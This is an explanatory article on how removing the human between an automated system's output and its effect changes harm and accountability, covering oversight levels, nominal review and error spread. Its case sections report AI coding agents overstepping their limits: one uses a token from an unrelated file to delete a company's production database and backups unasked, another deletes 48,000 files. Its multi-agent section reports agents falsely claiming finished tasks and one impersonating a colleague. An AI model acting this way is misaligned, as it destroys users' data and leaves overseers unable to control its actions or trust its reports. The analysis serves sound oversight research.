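# Directness of impact: how systems that act without a human in the loop change who is harmed and who answers for it

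## What does it mean for a system to act without a human in between?

Directness of impact is the degree to which an automated system changes the world without a person between its output and the result. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term as one of four characteristics that make software more like an agent. The term also applies to older systems, such as a benefits computer that cuts off a payment or a trading program that places orders. Removing the person matters because a loan officer or caseworker could often stop a mistake, and was also the person people complained to and courts could question.

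A bank can use software in several ways to refuse a $10,000 loan to an applicant whose credit score falls below a cutoff. The software might display the score and a suggested refusal, leaving a loan officer to read the file and write the decision. It might draft the refusal and hold it until the officer clicks "approve". It might schedule the letter for five o'clock and send it unless the officer stops it. Or it might send the refusal as soon as it computes the score, without anyone at the bank reviewing it.

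A recommending system produces output that has no effect until a person acts on it. An executing system's output takes effect unless someone stops or reverses it. Both can send an applicant the same refusal letter, but they behave differently if the officer handling the case goes home sick at noon. If the software only advises or needs the officer's approval, the file waits until somebody picks it up. If the officer only has a veto, the refusal goes out at five anyway. An officer who must approve each refusal is called a human in the loop, and one who watches and may veto is called a human on the loop.

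Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make the same distinction in causal terms. They call required approval a "gate", since no decision is issued without it, and a veto a "switch", since it can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The distinction doesn't depend on elapsed time. If the bank holds the day's refusals overnight and an officer can withdraw any of them before morning, the officer still has a veto. An officer who audits last week's refusals on Monday may improve next week's, but can't stop last week's because the applicants have already received their letters.

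When software acts alone, people still choose the cutoff it applies and read its monthly figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these people as "over the loop". In that position, they learn late that an individual has been harmed.

### Directness and the other marks of agency

Chan and colleagues list three further characteristics. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead. They give the example of a literature review, for which the user of a search engine types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, and writes the text. With a more agentic system, the user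 supplies only the topic, and the system searches for the papers and compiles the review.

Several of these characteristics increase together in that example, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can occur separately, as in lending software. Suppose a single line of code refuses any applicant whose debts exceed 40 percent of income. The rule involves no planning and leaves nothing unspecified, but once the bank has its software mail the refusals automatically, the rule's impact is about as direct as a system's can be. By contrast, a program that plans a two-year restructuring of the applicant's debts has no direct impact if it only produces a memo.

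The nearest everyday word for directness of impact is autonomy, though Chan and colleagues say it also overlaps with their other three characteristics of agency. They avoid the word because it combines properties they want to keep separate. They consider a factory robot autonomous but not agentic, because it can work for long periods without an operator but affects only the product in front of it. The example fits their own definition a little awkwardly, since a welding robot does alter the world with nobody in between. The robot acts directly but can change little, so measurements of directness have to separate how much an output can change from whether a person stands between it and the world.

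*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) drew on the definition's four characteristics to decide which systems to include in a public database of 67 AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code repository. According to the paper, a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code that it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly.

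### Scales of automation, from submersibles to AI agents

Engineers were grading how much control humans keep long before anyone built such agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, which are reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024). At level 1, the human does everything except the implementation, which the computer handles. The computer then takes over more of the choices. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts after giving the human plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mostly in whether it reports to the human every time, only when asked, or only what it chooses to report. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the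 job at all.

| Handling of the loan refusal | If the officer does nothing | Nearest level in Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | No decision | 2 to 4 |
| Software acts after approval | No decision | 5 |
| Software acts unless vetoed | Refusal goes out | 6 |
| Software acts alone | Refusal goes out | 7 to 10 |

Baum and Laux object that such a scale treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, although it is a change in kind. They are right in the applicant's case. Tsamados and colleagues add that nobody has given proper guidance on how to adapt the levels to different settings, and that the scale has lost favour even with its original authors. They also cite other critics who say that it has little empirical validation and does not address moral responsibility. Many later scales nevertheless derive from it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework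 (ARC)* (2026) traces its influence through the levels of driving automation to current scales for AI agents.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed one of those current scales, which sorts agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate the roles with the same model, tools, computer and request each time, the request being for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take control at any point. A *consultant* gives feedback but may have no way to take over. An *approver* is contacted only when the agent is blocked, for example by a login screen, or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

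Since the model never changes, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. That seems right, and it means a developer cannot escape blame by saying that a better model required removing the human.

On their scale, the approver sits at level 4 of 5 because the agent acts freely between requests for approval; an agent that had to consult its user before every action would rank low. Their "user" may also be another AI agent, so a program that waits for a second program's permission involves a user but no human. Their scale describes the user's position, and Sheridan and Verplank's describes the operator's. Neither scale covers the loan applicant, who is an affected person, meaning someone subject to the action whether or not they chose to use the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) examines whether such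 a person can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

### What the person in between may supply

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what that person should do, as *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out. The paper lists nine possible roles, and a single loan officer might fill several of them in one morning.

An officer who reviews the software's decisions can stop errors, such as an applicant being matched to a stranger's unpaid bill. An officer who reads many files may also notice a pattern across them, such as a run of refusals from one neighborhood. Crootof, Kaminski and Price divide this second role into correcting bias and what they call resilience, where a person recognizes that the system has gone wrong and shuts it down. They also list "friction" as a role. Slowness can be useful because an officer who reads each letter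 before signing it limits how many bad letters can go out in an hour.

A human in between can also give reasons. People accept a decision more readily when someone explains it, and they can't answer a case against them without knowing what it is. Mercy is closest to what Crootof, Kaminski and Price call situational correction, which means correcting the bad result a sound general rule gives in an unusual case. In their example, software estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will not accept one. A physician who knows this would question the estimate.

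Some people hold that only humans can judge what ought to happen in such unusual cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, gives one reason, according to a review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. It argues that in a democracy, whoever dispenses justice should also be subject to judgment under the same laws, as a loan officer can be refused a loan. Better software would not overcome this objection, which is about who has standing to judge.

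The officer can also be held to account, but philosophers disagree over whether anyone deserves the blame when software acts instead. Chan and colleagues maintain that calling software agentic does not shift moral responsibility onto it.

Several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price note that a regulator may want a human present even if the system performs somewhat worse as a result. Showing that the software errs less often than the officer is therefore only part of the case for removing the officer. The three also list less admirable roles, such as the "stand-in", whose presence serves as proof that something has been done.

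### Review on paper and review in practice

Suppose the bank sends its officer 400 drafted refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each with no breaks. The officer is still a human in the loop, because no letter goes out without a click, and Baum and Laux would still call the click a gate "however routine". But if the click almost never changes the outcome, the bank has nominal review, meaning human approval that exists only on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as what usually happens to approval when throughput is heavy.

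A reviewer may have enough time and still lack capacity, information or authority, and Baum and Laux say that the right causal position is worth little without these. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe an accident in which the crew lacked information. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, which in theory gave the crew more control. But manual mode also removed safeguards and let steering pass between stations unnoticed. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman realized the wrong station was steering.

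Even a reviewer with time and information may defer to a machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The reviewer can then keep the formal authority to overrule the machine without exercising it in practice. Institutions have a motive to let this happen. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that if a rule exempts systems in which a human plays some part, institutions have an incentive to say that a system has a human in the loop and give no further detail. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money on its own carries similar risks to one that can do so after a simple click from its user, whatever their official autonomy levels.

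Conversely, someone on the loop who has not intervened for a month may be watching closely, and would have stopped a bad refusal had one appeared. A low override rate does not by itself prove that review is nominal, since a careful officer checking excellent software would seldom disagree with it. Real review differs from nominal review in its catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer stops before they take effect, but nobody can compute that rate without knowing where the errors were.

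Even a human's formal position in a process depends on where one draws the boundaries of that process. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the car asks the driver to confirm; on the loop for the route, which the driver can override; and out of the loop for emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to intervene. Lending has the same problem when one company computes the credit score and another refuses the loan. Baum and Laux note that in the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

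### Measuring directness in AI agents

The most detailed usage figures for current agents come from Anthropic, which sells such agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude, the company's own model, to classify 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls made through the company's public programming interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. A human appeared to be in the loop "in some way" in 73 percent of the calls. In 80 percent, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8 percent of actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

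That is about 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement and 8,000 irreversible calls. The first number is probably too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, those indicating no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some calls labeled as having human involvement had none. The company therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Humans were involved in 87 percent of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

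Individual users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, make the same move. By default, they must approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, or from in the loop to on the loop, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. This reading is plausible for programming, but Anthropic concedes that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks that need more input, and that software is unusually easy to test before release. The findings therefore offer little reassurance about loan decisions.

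Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, instead measured what agents have the tools to do. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyze it, and "action" tools that modify something outside the agent. Action tools grew from 27 percent of usage in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein measured usage by downloads and could not observe whether anyone ran the tools afterwards. Stein also could not tell from the tools whether a person approves each action, because that depends on how someone configures the agent. Still, the growth suggests that agents are quickly gaining the means to act, and Anthropic's snapshot of human involvement covers only a few months around the start of 2026.

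Usage data of this kind has large gaps. Anthropic sees only its own traffic, nearly half of which is software engineering, and cannot tell a real trade from a simulated one. It may miss a human who reviews the work later. Because it samples single calls, it cannot reconstruct the combined effect of a series of harmless-looking steps. The percentages do not show whether the person involved read anything before clicking, so they cannot be used to distinguish effective review from nominal review. They also provide little information about the people affected. A bank can delete a mistaken loan refusal from its database in seconds, and a classifier would reasonably label the action reversible, even if the applicant has already lost the apartment the loan was for.

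## How far does a mistake spread when nobody checks it first?

A single wrongful loan refusal hurts one applicant. Faulty software keeps issuing wrongful refusals until somebody notices and stops it, and simple arithmetic gives the number that pile up in the meantime:

errors standing when someone finds the fault = decisions per day × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × days until detection

An error is "standing" if it has taken effect and nobody has corrected it yet.

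### A worked example

Suppose a large lender's software decides 10,000 applications a day and gets 2 percent, or 200, wrong (all figures here are illustrative). A reviewer who catches 60 percent of these errors stops 120 a day and misses 80. If the lender discovers the fault after two days, 160 wrong decisions will be in effect.

Without a reviewer, all 200 daily errors would take effect. Since nobody reads the files, the lender would learn of the fault only when complaints accumulated after 30 days. By then, 6,000 wrong decisions would be standing, 37.5 times as many as with one. The table separates the two differences between these cases.

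| Errors standing | Fault found after 2 days | Fault found after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 60 percent | 160 | 2,400 |
| No reviewer | 400 | 6,000 |

Earlier detection reduces the number of errors by a factor of 15, and catching individual errors reduces it by a factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, where such factors add up, detection accounts for about three quarters of the gap. In a plain count of errors, the split depends on which change the lender makes first. If it speeds up detection first, that prevents 5,600 errors and the reviewer's catches prevent another 240. If it hires the reviewer first, the catches prevent 3,600 errors and faster detection prevents another 2,240.

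A lender that has no reviewer but finds its faults within two days is left with 400 uncorrected errors. A lender whose reviewer fixes individual files for a month, without mentioning that they look alike, is left with 2,400. The most valuable thing a reviewer does may therefore be to report the pattern. In practice, though, correcting files and spotting patterns are hard to separate, because people notice patterns by reading files, and nominal review provides neither benefit. A reviewer who stops 120 bad decisions a day has many chances to notice what they have in common.

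Lasting harm is the number of errors times the average harm per error times the share of errors that nobody can undo. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant $500 and one in ten is irreversible, the lasting harm is $8,000 with the reviewer and $300,000 without. This leaves out temporary harm, such as a week of worry before the lender corrects its mistake. It also treats the irreversible share as fixed. That share probably grows the longer an error goes undetected, so the formula understates the damage from slow detection. An applicant can still rent the apartment if the lender corrects the refusal the next morning, but probably not if the correction takes a month.

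### Errors with a shared cause

The formula gives an average, and two systems with the same average can make very different numbers of errors on a bad day. Let *n* be the number of decisions in a day and *e* the probability that any one of them is wrong. Each decision has a variance of *e*(1 − *e*), which is 0.0196 for the lender. If the errors are independent, the variances add up to *ne*(1 − *e*), or 196 for 10,000 decisions. The standard deviation is the square root of 196, or 14, so nearly every day brings between 160 and 240 errors.

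Errors made by one program are rarely independent. A bad data feed or a misplaced decimal point affects many applicants at once. If *r* is the correlation between any two decisions' errors, every pair adds to the variance, and the total becomes:

variance = *n* × *e*(1 − *e*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.01, the last factor is about 101, so the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 141, while the expected number of errors stays at 200. A correlation this small would be hard to detect by comparing two applicants' files, but its effect adds up across the roughly 50 million pairs in 10,000 decisions.

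That correlation could arise if the software made about 186 errors on 99 days out of 100, slightly fewer than before, and about 1,590 on the hundredth day because of a shared fault. The daily average would still be 200, as it was with independent errors, but an office that can correct 200 wrong decisions a day would need more than a week to clear the backlog.

Human officers can also share a cause of error, such as a manual that misstates a rule. But they make separate mistakes as well, so replacing 50 officers with one program will usually raise the correlation between errors even if it lowers the error rate. A jump from 186 errors to 1,590 is at least easier to notice than a steady number of errors, but this only helps if the software once worked properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a flawed method to calculate welfare debts from the start, and it ran for years.

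### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was updating the program on eight servers, and a technician missed one.

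The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signaled to this code when an order was complete, and nobody had retested the code. The update reused an old switch, which, when the market opened, turned on the new code on seven servers and the abandoned code on the eighth. The eighth server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. As a result, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order and nearly 1,500 per second.

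The formula fits the case well if time is measured in minutes instead of days. The fault lasted less than an hour, but the program was so fast that it still made millions of errors. The errors all had the same cause, and the seven correctly updated servers did not offset them. The harm also reached people who had no dealings with Knight. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have.

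No human could have approved 1,500 trades a second, so a useful check would have had to come earlier. According to the SEC's order, a simple double-check of the update could have revealed the missed server, but Knight had no written procedure requiring one.

Knight also had a warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the abandoned code and reported an error. Anyone who understood the first email had almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 to prevent all the bad trades. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

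Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts. They could not trace its source quickly, and the firm had not connected its monitoring screen to anything that would halt the orders. The formula's "days until detection" therefore has to mean the time until somebody stops the fault, which at Knight was much longer than the time until somebody noticed a problem.

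### PocketOS, 2026

In April 2026 an AI coding agent used one command to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. Nobody had requested or approved it.

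The count of errors is almost useless in this case. There was one error, and Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Nearly all of the damage comes from the other two factors, harm per error and the share that nobody can undo. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

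The agent made the deletion through Railway's programming interface, which is meant for scripts and gave no time to undo it. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both routes.

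Railway eventually recovered the data, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane has confirmed this. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so his claim that three months of reservations were gone was too pessimistic. But Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours, and restoring a database on Monday doesn't undo the disruption to a rental company's business on Saturday.

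The absence of a human seems to have contributed to this deletion, although people also delete live databases by mistake and Railway's system would have obeyed the same command from a person. Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it, and that someone who realizes they have made a mistake stops and asks for help. This is generous to people, since Knight's staff made their crisis worse in 2012 while trying to fix it, but it seems right here. An engineer asked to approve the words "delete volume" during a routine test would have had an obvious reason to hesitate.

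Agents can also make many errors quickly. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which is more than 400 files a second and too fast for anyone watching to read the names.

### The San Francisco blackout, 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before crossing and stays where it is until the worker answers. Much of the trouble during the outage came from waiting for this human in the loop.

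Some traffic lights were dark from noon, and the cars coped for several hours, according to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark lights.

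*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It concedes that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and says that busy city workers left many incidents unrecorded. The ambulance delay is better evidence than the total because dispatch records link it to a particular car.

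A shared cause was at work here too, but this one made many cars request help at about the same time. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That can be ample when cars need help at different times, but it fails abruptly when they all need it together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that operators can answer 25 requests a minute and 30 arrive, an overload of only 20 percent. The queue grows by five cars a minute, so after 55 minutes 275 cars are waiting and the last in line faces an 11-minute wait.

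Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking each other, and that remote helpers who treat each car separately may find such a jam hard to clear.

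If only wrong actions count as errors, the formula gives a low count for that evening. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. But a car blocked the ambulance by doing nothing. A loan application left overnight harms at most the applicant, while a car waiting in the street gets in other people's way. Requiring human approval is therefore a safe default only when the system can safely do nothing while it waits.

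Waymo added internal alerts for sudden surges in requests. It also now tells its cars when an area has lost power, so that they ask remote workers for confirmation less often. The company said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but the workers will also miss any mistakes they would have caught in the dropped checks. Waymo doesn't estimate in either of its accounts how many mistakes they were catching.

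### Errors passed between agents

In all three cases so far, the fault started in one place and people dealt with the result. When AI agents work in teams, another agent may be the first to receive a wrong output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how that agent can accept the error as valid input, so that a mistake that would have stayed isolated in a single-agent system starts a chain of errors.

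Whether an error dies out as agents pass it on depends on how many agents read each output and how often they adopt an error in it. Suppose three agents read each output and each adopts an error 30 percent of the time. Each error then leads to 0.9 more on average, and the chain fades after about ten errors in all. If the agents adopt errors 40 percent of the time, each error leads to 1.2 more on average, and the number grows at every step until something stops it. A modest difference in how well agents check what they receive can therefore determine whether an error dies out or keeps spreading. Sakib and Das (2026) note in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* that when agents exchange their reasoning, one can correct another's mistake or mislead an agent that was right.

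Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how a planted factual error affects the accuracy of teams of AI agents. The teams, built on three open-weight Qwen models, answered questions that required combining facts from several documents. They worked in six arrangements, including voting, debate and a simple sequence. An error in the input shared by all the agents lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with about 2 to 4 points when the error was in only one agent's input.

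In these teams, a shared source of error did far more damage than an error that had to pass from one agent to the next. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. The tests only involved answering questions, whereas an agent with a payment account could act on a planted error before another agent could correct it.

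Having one agent review another's work helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss 40 percent of errors will together miss 16 percent if their misses are independent, but still 40 percent if they miss the same errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the classical results on combining judgments assume independent errors, whereas agents often share training data and fail in similar ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same point about teams in which every agent runs on the same model.

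Agents may not act on evidence of a mistake even when it is in plain view. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. That is about 60 runs in which the evidence went unused, as it did in Knight's unread emails. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

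In one example from a simulated software company, an agent needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so these percentages leave out runs in which agents caught an error and recovered. The study therefore can't show how often agents correct one another. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of them.

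Observations of agents with real tools are rarer. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail. The eleven case studies include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, and agents caught in loops that wasted resources. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task, but the state of the system showed otherwise. Under the formula, a false report of success is especially harmful because it delays the search for a fault.

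The study shows that agents can set off failures in each other, but it does not measure how often this happens. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and humans initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the features meant to let them work unprompted, and those features were often broken. Teams of agents that run for weeks without human prompting could behave better or worse.

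### What a reviewer costs

The formula leaves out the errors a reviewer can introduce. The lender's reviewer also sees 9,800 correct decisions a day and will overturn some of them. Wrongly overturning 1 percent creates 98 new errors a day, against 120 caught. Above roughly 1.2 percent, the reviewer creates more errors than they stop. This threshold falls as the software improves. If the software errs in only 0.2 percent of cases, a reviewer with the same catch rate stops 12 errors a day, and the threshold is about one correct decision in 800. A reviewer who slightly exceeds it may still be worth having because of earlier detection, which was the larger benefit in the worked example.

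While the faulty orders were still going out, Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the abandoned code on those servers too, and the SEC found that it made the problem worse. The staff had the authority to intervene and good reason to act quickly, but they had misdiagnosed the fault, and Knight had given them no procedure for such an emergency.

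The other cost of review is delay. Suppose review holds up each of the lender's 10,000 decisions for a day, and the wait costs the average applicant $1, or $10,000 in total. If each wrong decision costs $500, the 120 that the reviewer stops would have cost $60,000, so review is worth the delay. At $6 per applicant, the delay would cost as much as review saves, and someone who needs the loan to pay this week's rent could easily lose more than that.

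## Does a human reviewer make the outcome safer?

Whether human review is worthwhile depends largely on how many errors the reviewer catches. The 60 percent catch rate in the lender's example was invented, and real rates vary widely. In some experiments, trained professionals accepted most of the wrong advice they received. Workers in one county office, however, overrode a faulty score so often that some of its errors had almost no effect.

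### Wrong advice in the clinic

To measure a catch rate, researchers must know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant the errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 mammography study in which Dratsch and colleagues did this. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented the product and controlled its suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

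| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong after a wrong suggestion. With a catch rate of 20 percent, the lender's reviewer would stop 40 of the 200 daily errors instead of 120.

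The product in the experiment was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, which gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious, and most still deferred to it. No hospital would keep a product with that error rate, so the experiment is unrealistic in that respect. A product that erred once in 500 images would give radiologists far fewer chances to become suspicious.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a later review of AI in medical education, reports similar findings. It describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. According to the review, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable (it presumably means the odds, since a probability above 10 percent cannot rise tenfold). Wrong advice made the professionals much less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs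 more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Explanations from the software do not reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign of such deference. The trial randomly assigned some consultations to include a chatbot. If physicians had been copying its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians without it. A classifier used to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the trial found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence that physicians catch errors, because the comparison did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and the notes would also have matched if the physicians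 had ignored it.

### Overriding is not the same as catching

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan, which an investment tripled, and decided how much to send back to the lender.

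The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

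Even when the model's output clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, whether the model was fair or generic. The generic models still biased their decisions. Professionals who decided alone favored women, those with a fair model favored neither gender, and those with a generic model favored men. The generic models also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair models did not remove nationality bias.

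Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. A bank with these reviewers could truthfully tell a regulator that its staff often overrule the software, even while the software made its lending more discriminatory. Most of the reviewers would also have earned significantly more by following either kind of model every time.

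Under the pay scheme, a professional who resisted the biased advice could expect to lose money, because the generic lending model was right 92 percent of the time in the researchers' tests and the fair one 85 percent. Only a few euros were at stake, and unlike real recruiters, the participants did not meet the candidates. But real recruiters also work for employers who reward performance, and in follow-up interviews the participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

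HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Sometimes they saw simulated AI recommendations beforehand that favored some racial groups, and their choices mirrored the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little in the files to weigh against the recommendations.

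### The child-welfare screeners

Call workers at a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for risk. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labeled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

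Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look like a family with none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen, using data on 11,802 reports.

When the score shown was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 percent of reports for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30 percent otherwise. They sent reports that should have carried the mandatory label for investigation at nearly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings also supported the workers' decisions. Of the families they visited in the 11-to-15 group, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

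Workers were worse at spotting when the tool overstated risk. They closed 34 percent of all reports that the tool labeled mandatory and 43 percent of those it gave that label by mistake, a modest difference. A family wrongly labeled high-risk was therefore still more likely than not to be investigated.

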